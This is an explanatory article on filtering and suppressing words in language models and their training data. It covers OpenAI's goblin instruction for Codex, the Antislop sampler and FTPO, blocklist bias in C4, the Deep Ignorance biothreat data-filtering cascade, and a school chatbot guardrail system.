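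OpenAI has not published counts with and without the instruction. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* cites LMArena, a site where users compare the answers of anonymous models. LMArena, which runs GPT-5.5 without the instruction, confirmed that the model used more words such as "gremlin" and "troll". This supports OpenAI's view that the habit is in the model, but doesn't show how well the instruction suppresses it.

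Some users liked the goblins, so OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban. The command deletes every line of the instructions that contains the word "goblins". This word filter is reliable because it is only used on one text, which its author has already read.

OpenAI does not appear to have published counts for models trained after it removed the reward and filtered the data, so it is unknown whether those two remedies worked.

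### Does it help to tell a model not to use a word?

An instruction that forbids a word has to mention it, and the mention might make the model more likely to use the word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested this with 2,500 questions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each question had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured how likely the model was to give this answer, then told it not to use the word and sampled 16 replies to each question.

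The instruction failed more often when the model had been likelier to give the word in the first place. If that probability was below 20%, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of replies. If it was 80% or more, the word appeared in 44%. Rana summarises the trend with a logistic curve, in which *P* is the original probability:

probability of using the forbidden word = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*))

The curve gives about 5% when *P* is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. It describes averages, and individual questions varied widely around it.

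Rana then divided the questions by whether the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. Among the questions where the word's original probability was highest, the instruction cut that probability by 90 percentage points when it succeeded but by only 19 when it failed. In most failures, therefore, the instruction lowered the word's probability too little. In 27% of failures it made the word more likely, as it also did in 13% of successes.

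Backfiring was most common with words the model had been unlikely to use, and "goblin" is probably unlikely at most points in an answer about software. In Rana's figures for questions where the forbidden word's original probability was below 20%, that probability fell by an average of 2 points in 942 successes and rose by an average of 41 points in 62 failures. Together, these figures imply that the instruction slightly raised the word's average probability for these questions.

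The test was hard because the model had to answer in one word and the correct word was forbidden. Codex can nearly always replace "goblin" with "bug" or "problem". But a long answer has hundreds of places where "goblin" could appear. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at each word, about one 500-word answer in 20 would still contain it. Rana also tested only one small model, and GPT-5.5 may follow instructions much better.

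*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also studied this rebound, in which telling a model not to mention something makes it more likely to do so. The study measured word probabilities rather than the text models wrote, so it can't show how often a user would see the forbidden word.

Neither study tested a habit that training had recently strengthened. Zhao and colleagues came closer, though they tested a behaviour rather than a word. They fine-tuned a small model until it accepted every harmful request in their test, then used a system prompt to tell it to refuse them. It still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. The instruction removed most but not all of the trained habit, and the same may well be true of the goblins in Codex.

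Rana suggests writing instructions that don't name the forbidden word, and filtering the finished text where the model is strongly inclined to use it. For example, OpenAI could have told Codex to use plain technical language without metaphors. That would be less precise, since it would also rule out metaphors that don't mention creatures, some of which are useful. Instructions can also prohibit words they don't list. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models play the word game Taboo, and the prompt prohibits the listed words and any word formed from the same root. The study compares this kind of instruction with blocking the words during generation, as the Antislop method does with overused phrases, and with suppressing the corresponding concepts inside the model.

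### Counting words to find a fault

The goblin investigation depended on counting words, a much simpler method than the training it was checking. Codex could help even if the model running in it had the goblin habit, because people can check whether a reply contains "goblin" and what score it received. But a count only covers the words that somebody thought to include, and OpenAI counted goblins in November because one researcher had happened to notice them.

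In November 2026, Vals, a company that tests AI models, looked for swearing, mostly in the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes on its way to an answer. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026), a post on a blog about strong language, reports that Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, wrote "fuck" 316 times in 2,655 attempts at tasks.

This is an average of about one swear word for every eight runs, but 241 of the 316 uses came from two runaway runs. The word appeared in only 50 runs, under 2% of the total. Leaving out the two runaway runs cuts the number of uses from 316 to 75, but the number of runs with swearing only falls from 50 to 48. The number of runs is therefore the better measure for most purposes.

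OpenAI's 66.7% figure for the Nerdy personality is a share of goblin mentions, so a long fantasy story with a goblin in every paragraph would count many times. ChatGPT writes so many replies that a few such stories would hardly change the figure, but the share of replies with at least one goblin would have been safer to publish.

Vals then checked 102 models in 200,353 runs, and 14 of them swore. 24.kg's *Искусственный интеллект начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач*, a Kyrgyz news report in Russian, reports 635 cases in total and says that only Inkling 2 Small sometimes swore in replies to users. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs.

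These results depend on what counts as swearing. Vals treated "WTF" as a form of "fuck", and "WTF" was the expression MiMo-V2.6-Pro used most, so a stricter rule might have changed the ranking. Vals also had to exclude Brainfuck, a programming language, and FucK, a genetic label. Otherwise a model that correctly named the language it was asked to write in would have counted as swearing. Inkling 2 Small ranked second, ahead of a model that swore in 4.5% of its runs, but in the earlier count "fuck" appeared in under 2% of Inkling 2 Small's runs. The two counts must have used different runs or different rules.

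Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals reports, found that models swear when they are stuck. According to Hindustan Times' *LLMs are developing filthy mouths*, 12% of runs with swearing succeeded, compared with 39% of all runs. Difficult tasks probably cause both the swearing and the failures, and Frank guesses that swearing has become more common because companies now train models on harder tasks. If the 12% figure holds generally, a developer who used swearing to find failed runs would be right about 88% of the time, but would miss nearly all of the failures, since only about 0.3% of runs contained swearing. A word filter on the working notes would remove even this clue without helping the models get unstuck.

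## Antislop: banning thousands of phrases while the model writes

OpenAI found its goblins because a researcher happened to notice the word. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such words by comparing the words and short phrases in a model's writing with those in human writing. The paper calls the overused ones "slop" and presents two ways to suppress them. The Antislop sampler is software that intervenes while the model is choosing tokens, and FTPO is a training method that changes the model itself. Both use a blocklist of up to 8,000 words and phrases, which a program can compile.

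### Measuring overuse

The program divides a pattern's frequency in model text by its frequency in human text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the pattern as often as people do. Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit writing prompts. For the human frequencies, they used the software library wordfreq for single words, and Reddit fiction and the old books in Project Gutenberg for two- and three-word phrases. They removed common words such as "the" before counting phrases, so "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper".

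In stories by gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text. The ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs". Many models overuse the same words. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models tested.

A word can have a huge ratio and still be rare in the model's text. Suppose people write a certain name once in 100 million words and a model writes it once in 10,000. The ratio is 10,000, but the name appears only ten times in 100,000 words of the model's text. If people use another word once in 1,000 words and the model uses it twice, the ratio is only 2, but the same 100,000 words contain 100 extra uses.

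The ratio also depends on the human text chosen for comparison. Most models overuse words such as "nodded", "whispered" and "leaned", which are common in novels. Because wordfreq isn't limited to fiction, the high ratios for these words may partly reflect the genre rather than the model.

Lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) covers 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages from 18 models. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry", both notorious signs of AI writing, no more often than people did. Only the em dash was far more common in the models' text than in human text across all four genres. These texts weren't fiction, so the results don't contradict those of Paech and colleagues. But a developer who bans "tapestry" because of its reputation may be blocking a word that the model no longer overuses.

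Combining such counts into one score requires choosing weights. Paech's later Slop-Score gives 60% of the weight to overused words, 25% to constructions like "not X, but Y" and 15% to three-word phrases, according to *Output-Space Search* (2026). Roongta and colleagues tried 500 random weightings of their own four measures, and none reproduced the full ranking of the 18 models. Readers' votes were too noisy to determine the order.

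### Why banning tokens blocks other words

A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Many providers let developers add a fixed number, called a logit bias, to a token's logit. Adding −100 makes the token practically impossible. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that the bias is the same at every step and in every context. A ban made this way therefore stays in force when the user asks for the word.

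Banning a word's first token also blocks every other word that starts with that token. If the model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, a developer who bans the first token also blocks "cat". In *Don't Say It!*, which used an Italian version of Taboo, the software banned every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. This banned an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. On one card, the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contained the Italian for "for" and "the", and the software banned 2,171 tokens, including one for "permitting".

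Even so, the broad bans did little visible harm in that game. Gemma, one of the two models tested, followed the rules in 98.5% of its descriptions with the fixed bans and 96.4% with a method that went back and replaced each forbidden word. The other model guessed the hidden words about equally well from both sets of descriptions. But the descriptions had a 30-word limit and each card had only a few forbidden words, whereas the Antislop lists have thousands of entries.

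### Going back to the first token

The Antislop sampler waits until a whole listed phrase has appeared, then works as follows:

1. The software stores the probabilities of the candidate tokens at each position as the model writes.
2. It checks the new text for listed phrases. It matches whole words, so "cat" on the list doesn't block "cation", and the Scunthorpe problem doesn't arise.
3. When it finds a listed phrase, it goes back to the position of the phrase's first token.
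4. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.
5. It discards candidates that are much less probable than the leading one, a step called min-p filtering, and draws again from the rest.
6. If it draws the same token again, it lets the phrase stand and ignores it from then on, which prevents an endless loop.

The model can still write "category" after the sampler has removed "catatonic", because the sampler lowered the probability of "cat" only at the position where "catatonic" began.

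A strength of 0 changes nothing. At 0.2 the token keeps a hundredth of its probability, at 0.4 a ten-thousandth, and at 1 a ten-billionth, which in practice is a complete ban. Paech and colleagues call anything weaker a soft ban, because a listed phrase can still appear if the model gives it a high enough probability.

In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, while the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the sampler cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. It also discards any candidate with less than a tenth of the top candidate's probability. "Mural" has only about a twentieth, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the model can continue the essay.

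With these settings, a listed phrase can return only if its first token was originally at least ten times as probable as the best alternative. It is certain to return if the token was more than 1,000 times as probable, as in the example, where the ratio was 1,980.

### Can probability stand in for context?

OpenAI's goblin instruction required the model to judge whether a creature was relevant. The soft ban uses the model's probabilities instead. When a user asks about tapestries, few other words fit, so "tapestry" has a very high probability. But a word can also have a high probability for bad reasons.

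The first row of this table is the example from Paech and colleagues, and the other three use invented probabilities. The strength is 0.2 in all four rows.

| Text so far | Listed word | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on weaving: "The art of" | "Tapestry", 0.99 | "Mural", 0.0005 | The word always returns |
| Travel article: "The city is a rich" | "tapestry", 0.60 | "mix", 0.20 | The sampler removes a cliché |
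| Castle story: "On the wall hung a" | "tapestry", 0.50 | "painting", 0.20 | The sampler removes a suitable word |
| Fairy tale: "Princess" | "Elara", 0.95 | Five other names, 0.01 each | The tic returns about one time in six |

The castle story contains a wrongful block, but a mild one, because a painting can hang there instead. The fairy tale contains a miss. A developer could prevent the miss by raising *s* to 0.4, which removes "Elara" completely, but then "Tapestry" would return in the weaving essay at most about one time in six, even though the user asked for it.

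Verbal tics can easily be this probable, because a model can be as likely to produce a tic as a word the user requested. Training can make tics more likely, as it did with the goblins. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on the "not X, but Y" habit, cites a large study in which models trained to follow instructions differed more from human style than models without that training.

Comparing a word's probability under different requests might better distinguish appropriate uses from tics. "Tapestry" is nearly certain after a request for an essay on tapestries and much less likely after most other requests, while a tic is likely after many different requests. The sampler uses only the probabilities for the text the model is currently writing.

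Paech and colleagues tested what happens when a user wants a listed phrase by asking for a 500-word story containing it exactly three times. The best setting was 0.4, which removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories but fully allowed them on request. An explicit request probably makes the phrase far more likely than "Tapestry" was in the essay example, which would explain why the stronger setting still allowed it. The test didn't cover words that a text needs but the user hasn't named, such as "catatonic" in a story about a psychiatric ward.

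The sampler can also ban sentence patterns using regular expressions, which are templates that match many strings. With templates for "It's not X, it's Y", it removed every match from the writing of qwen3-4b, a small model that overused the construction. But ordinary corrections have the same form. The published templates appear to match "The drug is not safe. It is toxic", in which case the sampler would go back to "not" and make it less likely. The model might then write "unsafe", but it might also write "safe". This hardly matters in a short story, and Paech and colleagues tested the sampler only on creative writing.

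### Training the ban into the model

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model to avoid the listed phrases without the sampler's help. The training examples come from the sampler: each time it goes back to remove a listed phrase, the program saves the text before the phrase, the token that began it, and several plausible replacements for that token. In one example, the text ends with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

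Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which FTPO calculates by adding three parts:

loss = preference + λ₁ × movement of the chosen and rejected tokens + λ₂ × movement of all other tokens

The two λs are weights that the developer sets.

The preference part is large when the rejected token has a higher logit than the chosen ones. For each chosen token it is log(1 + e^(*m* − Δ)), where Δ is the chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's logit, and *m* is the target lead, 2 by default. A lead of 2 makes the chosen token about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one. The program then averages over the chosen tokens, giving each less weight as it nears the target. If "Freya" trails "Elara" by 1, it has full weight. If it leads by 1, it has half weight, and if it leads by 2, it has none, so training stops pushing it up.

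The other two parts penalise the square of the distance each logit has moved from its value in the original model. The logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can move half a point without penalty, and are penalised lightly beyond that. All other logits are penalised more strongly for any movement, so learning to avoid "Elara" should hardly change how the model uses unrelated words.

These limits protect the quality of the model's writing. With the default settings, FTPO left the writing score at about 68 out of 100, the same as before training. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the stopping rule, the score fell to 20 and the model repeated single words. When they removed only the penalty on the chosen and rejected tokens, the score fell to 40. A much stronger penalty preserved the writing but reduced suppression from 85% to 56%.

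### The comparison on gemma-3-12b

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that also trains a model to prefer one output over another. DPO used the same examples but only one chosen token for each, and it lacked FTPO's stopping rule and separate penalties. In the table, suppression is how much less often the listed patterns appear, and diversity is how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model at 100.

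| Method | Patterns on the list | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

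FTPO removed more of the listed patterns than DPO at every list size, though only slightly more with 8,000 patterns, and it did far less damage to the writing. Part of DPO's damage came from its settings. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, a more cautious version of DPO reduced writing quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO.

Given a list of 1,000 patterns to remove, FTPO removed 89% of them from Mistral-Small's output but only 66% from Llama-3.3-70B's. Llama tended to become repetitive during this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues adjusted only its last layer.

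With a complete ban, the sampler removed all the listed patterns from gemma-3-12b's output, and the writing scored slightly higher than the original model's. This result doesn't apply to the soft ban that lets users request a phrase. Banning tokens was much worse. With 8,000 patterns, it reduced the writing score to 28, and the text became repetitive, ungrammatical and incoherent.

The sampler's main drawback is that it slows writing, because the model has to rewrite text each time the software goes back. With 1,000 patterns, a server produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so the same work took about three times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it produced 96% fewer, so the work took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few applications need such long lists and the software was not fully optimised. A model trained with FTPO doesn't need the sampler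 when it writes, so it avoids this slowdown.

GPT-5 gave the quality scores and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long stories, but language models can be biased graders. GPT-5's instructions mostly covered faults such as bad grammar, incoherence and repetition, so the scores are better evidence that FTPO didn't break the model than that readers would enjoy its stories more. Paech and colleagues ask for human raters to repeat the grading. Software calculated the suppression and diversity figures by counting, so they don't depend on a grader.

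### New favourites replace the old ones

Suppressing a listed word doesn't prevent the model from overusing another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. One of the models, a larger Gemma model trained with FTPO, avoided the names on its list, but other names became more common. When the researchers also told it in the prompt to avoid its 20 most frequent names, "Fitzwilliam" became its most common name, appearing 51 times.

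Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, and measured it as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. Without a ban, the chance averaged about 7.3%, nearly all of it from names the model already overused. A prompt banning the 20 most frequent names cut the chance of a match on those names to 0.2%, but raised the chance of a match on other names from about 0.3% to 1.4%. They conclude that lists displace repetition rather than remove it, but their figures are more favorable to lists, since the total still fell by more than three-quarters.

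However, another drawback of the ban was that models replaced familiar character names with invented ones. In English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

A longer list would catch some of the replacements. The Antislop program can also measure overuse again after the first round of bans and add whatever has become common, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list allow no later additions.

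Mozo Quesada and colleagues instead propose a method that keeps counting names as the model writes. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names and gives each set a probability. In the strictest version, software rejects any set containing a name given to 2% or more of the characters in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, then uses the most probable set that remains. This cut the chance of a shared name by 95%, though asking for five sets and choosing among them without counting cut it by 89%. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing but, unlike the Antislop sampler, doesn't need access to the model's token probabilities.

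The method is easier for names than for phrases, because software can replace a name without rewriting the sentence around it. In the same study, FTPO had some effect on sentence openings as well as names. After FTPO training, Gemma used its most common English openings half as often, but it used its most common Spanish opening as often as before.

Three readers, including the study's first author, also compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. A majority had a preference about the names in eight pairs. In six of those, they found the names from the counting method more natural than those in the ordinary story, a result that could be due to chance.

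## Deep Ignorance: a word list followed by a classifier for training data

The Antislop methods change how an existing model writes. A developer can also remove text before a model learns from it, as OpenAI did with creature words in its fine-tuning data. Pretraining data is far larger, often hundreds of millions of web pages, so people can read only a tiny sample of what a filter removes. Some developers have filtered it with a word list alone, and some have added classifiers. The Deep Ignorance project built a cascade, in which a classifier checks the documents that the word list flags.

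### The bad-words list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that developers used to train models such as T5. Its makers started with a web crawl from April 2019 and deleted every page containing any entry on a public blocklist called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A single use of "sex" was enough to remove a whole page. The list came from an earlier effort to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a wrongful block does almost no harm because the user can finish typing the word.

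In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. That version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those kept. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that removes any document with a single match tends to discard long documents, whatever their subject.

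Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the documents the list had removed and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list therefore removed much more than pornography. The 31% isn't a measure of the list's precision, though, because the list was also meant to catch hateful language, which can occur in a document on any subject.

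Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned any other identity in the audit. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. So most of the deletions in this small sample were what C4's makers intended, but the others included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

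The list also removed documents in some varieties of English much more often than others. It deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates are approximate, because a model trained on tweets estimated the dialect of each web page. Documents in African American and Hispanic-aligned English were rare even before the filter, and afterwards each group made up less than 0.1% of C4. One cause of the difference in removal rates may be that the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that whether such a word is offensive depends on who uses it, which a word list can't take into account.

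The audit recommends against using blocklists to build datasets from the web. It predicts that models trained on data filtered this way will work less well on text by and about minorities, but it didn't test this by training models with and without the blocklist.

### WanJuan-CC: classifiers beside the list

Three years later, *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described a dataset drawn from about 68 billion English web documents. The team still used a word list, with 36,289 words, but tried to leave out words that would delete too much. A list like that misses more unwanted text, so they added two classifiers. One learned to recognise toxic text from a public set of labelled online comments, and the other learned to recognise pornography mostly from pages on known pornographic sites. They also blocked about 13 million web domains.

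Unlike a cascade, WanJuan-CC drops a document if the word list, the domain list or either classifier flags it. The classifiers can therefore catch documents that the word list misses, but they can't restore a medical page that the list has wrongly flagged. Each new filter also wrongly blocks some documents. If the word list and the two classifiers each wrongly blocked a different 1% of the acceptable documents, the dataset would lose 3% of them. A cascade is more prone to misses, because both stages must flag a document before it is removed.

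### How a language model drafted the Deep Ignorance list

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data by subject rather than for offensive words. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A filter around such a model offers little protection, because whoever runs the model can remove the filter. The team therefore tried to keep the model from learning certain biology during training.

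Deep Ignorance targets knowledge that relates to biological weapons but is harmless in itself. The paper calls this biothreat proxy knowledge because it stands in for knowledge too dangerous to use in open research. An existing multiple-choice benchmark, WMDP-Bio, tests for it. The benchmark's makers also published two collections of scientific papers, one on the unwanted topics and one on general biology.

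The blocklist came out of these papers in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, went through 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics and extracted technical terms that seldom appear in general text.
2. The same model then considered each term by itself and decided whether it was relevant to biological risk.
3. Software kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the unwanted topics rather than in general biology papers.

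This left 6,178 terms. Under the 40% rule, a term could stay on the list even if most of its uses were in ordinary biology. A random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. Llama was instructed to leave out words that the Covid pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but "coronaviruses" is in the sample.

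Many of the listed terms have innocent uses, so the software flagged a document only if it contained two or more of them. This rule would not flag a news story that mentions one virus in passing, but it would still flag a textbook chapter on the immune system. It flagged about 35 million documents (8.42%) for the main training stage and about 8 million (9.36%) for a shorter final stage, called annealing, which uses a higher share of specialised text. About 30% of the annealing text was academic.

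### How accurate was the list?

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on documents they had not used to build it. On scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision. When they added web pages to the test, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%.

Both figures probably overstate how well the list works. The list had already flagged all the added web pages before Llama 3.3 70B labelled them as containing the unwanted knowledge or not, so they can't reveal what the list missed. The 98% therefore applies only to scientific papers like the ones that supplied the terms. Nobody measured how often the list missed a blog post or a lecture transcript on the same subject.

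The labels also give a rough estimate of the word list's precision on the open web, assuming the flagged pages were typical. Of about 75,000 flagged web pages across the training and test data, Llama labelled only about 8,500, or 11%, as containing the unwanted knowledge, even though its instructions were to count borderline cases as unwanted. Precision was higher on the test sets because more than a third of their documents were on the unwanted topics, a far larger share than on the web.

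### Training the second-stage classifier

The team's classifier was a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate it. They trained it on 198,184 documents, a third of which contained the unwanted knowledge. A classifier trained only on published papers might fail on a news article or an exam, so the team had a Llama model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. They also included the flagged web pages that Llama had labeled, and these pages made up 30% of the training documents.

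The same model therefore drafted the word list and supplied many of the labels used to train the classifier on when to override that list. If Llama 3.3 70B misclassified which biology was risky, the error could have entered both stages.

The classifier reads a long document in pieces and estimates the probability that each piece contains the unwanted knowledge. The cascade removes the document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold that the team chose to avoid misses. The word list flagged 9.36% of the final-stage documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the cascade removed 4.96%. Another version of the cascade, with the threshold raised to 0.5, removed only 2.02%.

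The published table of precision and recall covers only the word list. The team did not measure either filter on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. After reading some of the removed documents, they concluded that both filters probably had many false positives. Articles about the economic and social effects of Covid were often removed by mistake. One removed document was a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and another was about drought monitoring. Most of the removed posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes too.

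### What the extra precision bought

The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The first two columns of scores in the table are for biothreat questions, on which a filtered model should do badly. These scores test a filter's recall indirectly, since a model that can't answer the questions was presumably trained on little of the relevant text. Guessing would score 25% on both tests. In the first, the model is given four answers and picks one. In the second, software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others, which makes it harder to guess from the wording. MMLU is a broad exam in 57 subjects, LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and the average also includes two tests of common sense.

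| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Biothreat, four choices shown | Biothreat, answers scored separately | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| List | Cascade | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Cascade | Cascade | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
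| Cascade | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biothreat questions, and their results were close to chance when the software scored each answer separately. The filters must therefore have removed most of the text that mattered for these questions, although nobody counted how much they missed.

The paper's main comparison is between the second and third rows. For both models, the word list was the only filter in the main stage, which supplied 500 of the 550 billion training tokens. They differ only in the last 9% of training, so the comparison can't show what a classifier would have done in the main stage.

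For that last 9%, using the classifier doesn't seem to have reduced safety. The model with the cascade did slightly better than the list-only model on one biothreat test and slightly worse on the other. Each test had about 1,000 questions, so differences of two points could easily be due to chance.

The benefit was small too. The cascade raised the general average by 2.4 points over the list alone, but most of this came from LAMBADA, on which the cascade model beat even the unfiltered model by seven points. It's hard to see why removing biology papers would help a model finish passages of text. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on LAMBADA rather than 47.1%, which would shrink that lead to about two points. Without LAMBADA, the average is 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 58.3% for the list alone and 59.2% for the cascade in the final stage. The extra precision added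 about one point on average, and 1.6 points on MMLU. Some of that gain may have come from the replacement text. To keep the share of scientific text steady, the team replaced the documents that the cascade removed with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

The last two rows fill the gap in the main comparison with models that used the cascade in the main stage. Using the cascade there instead of the list did not improve MMLU scores. With the list in the final stage, both versions scored 43.2%, and with the cascade in the final stage, the version that also used it in the main stage scored slightly lower. This may be because the main stage consists of general web pages, and losing a few million news stories about Covid affects an exam score less than losing scientific papers.

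But general benchmarks are a poor measure of wrongful blocks. O'Brien and colleagues count only four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biology, so a model could lose much of its ordinary virology and immunology with little change in its average score. A developer building a model to help medical students would have more reason to pay for the classifier than these scores suggest.

### What the cascade cost

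The team calculated that the cascade added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed to train a model when they used it in both training stages, and 0.61% when they used it only in the final stage. They left out string matching because it runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation. About 70% of the 0.83% went into preparing the classifier, including rewriting the papers and labelling web pages. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the operations used in training. If flagged documents are of typical length, running it on every document would have taken about 3%.

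Measured in chip-hours, filtering took 18% as much as training one model, rather than 0.83%. The whole filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The percentage may be higher because the chips spent much of the run waiting for data or for the string matching. A developer who rents chips by the hour also pays for the waiting. But the filtered dataset can be used for any number of models, so the filtering cost per model falls with each one trained.

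These figures make the case for a cascade less obvious. If checking every document took 3% of the training compute, a developer worried about what the list misses might well choose to do so. If the chip-hours are the more accurate measure and the classifier used most of them, checking everything could have taken about twice as long as training the model.

### Knowledge and habits

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the biology removed from their training data, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards did. They could still answer biothreat questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so the filter doesn't help if the model can look up the information.

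C4's list was aimed at offensive language, and filtering may not work as well for that. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another team, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into giving harmful answers, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents and which a model can't infer. Rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on such facts. If this hypothesis, which is based on small models, is right, even a perfect classifier would not have made C4's filter very effective against offensive replies.

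### A pruned list for schools

A school chatbot must handle the same ambiguous words while a pupil waits for an answer. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the Educational Guardrail System, a set of filters for such chatbots, in *EGS*. They collected about 20,000 harmful keywords but let only 350 of them block a question outright.

To choose the 350, they first scored every keyword by how much more often it occurred in unsafe questions than in safe ones. The score is an odds ratio:

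score = (unsafe questions with the word / unsafe questions without it) ÷ (safe questions with the word / safe questions without it)

They add 1 to each count so that a word missing from one group doesn't cause a division by zero. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "hate speech" occurs in 200 of 10,000 unsafe questions and 20 of 10,000 safe ones. Its score is (201 / 9,801) ÷ (21 / 9,981), or about 9.7.

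Keywords such as "hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" tended to score highly, but they are bad filter terms because they also occur in legitimate lessons. For example, a pupil might ask "What is the difference between free speech and hate speech?" Nearly all classroom questions are safe, but the score doesn't reflect this because it compares equal-sized groups or corrects for their sizes. If one question in 200 is unsafe and the made-up rates above hold, about 95% of the questions containing "hate speech" are harmless. Fei and colleagues therefore had experts review the top 5% of keywords, and used feedback from the live system to remove noisy terms and add missing ones.

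Deep Ignorance uses a classifier to recheck training data that its word list flags, but this system blocks questions containing any of the 350 keywords without a second check, so that list has to be pruned carefully. A classifier reads the questions that these keywords don't block, and the system then checks the remaining keywords. Besides passing or blocking a question, the classifier can trigger a more cautious answer. If it gives a question a probability of harm above 0.92, the system blocks it. Between 0.04 and 0.92, the chatbot answers but is instructed to explain the risks and suggest something safer. A pupil whose question is wrongly flagged in this range therefore gets a cautious answer rather than a refusal. When a user asked for urban horror stories, for example, the chatbot warned that they might cause anxiety or disturb sleep.

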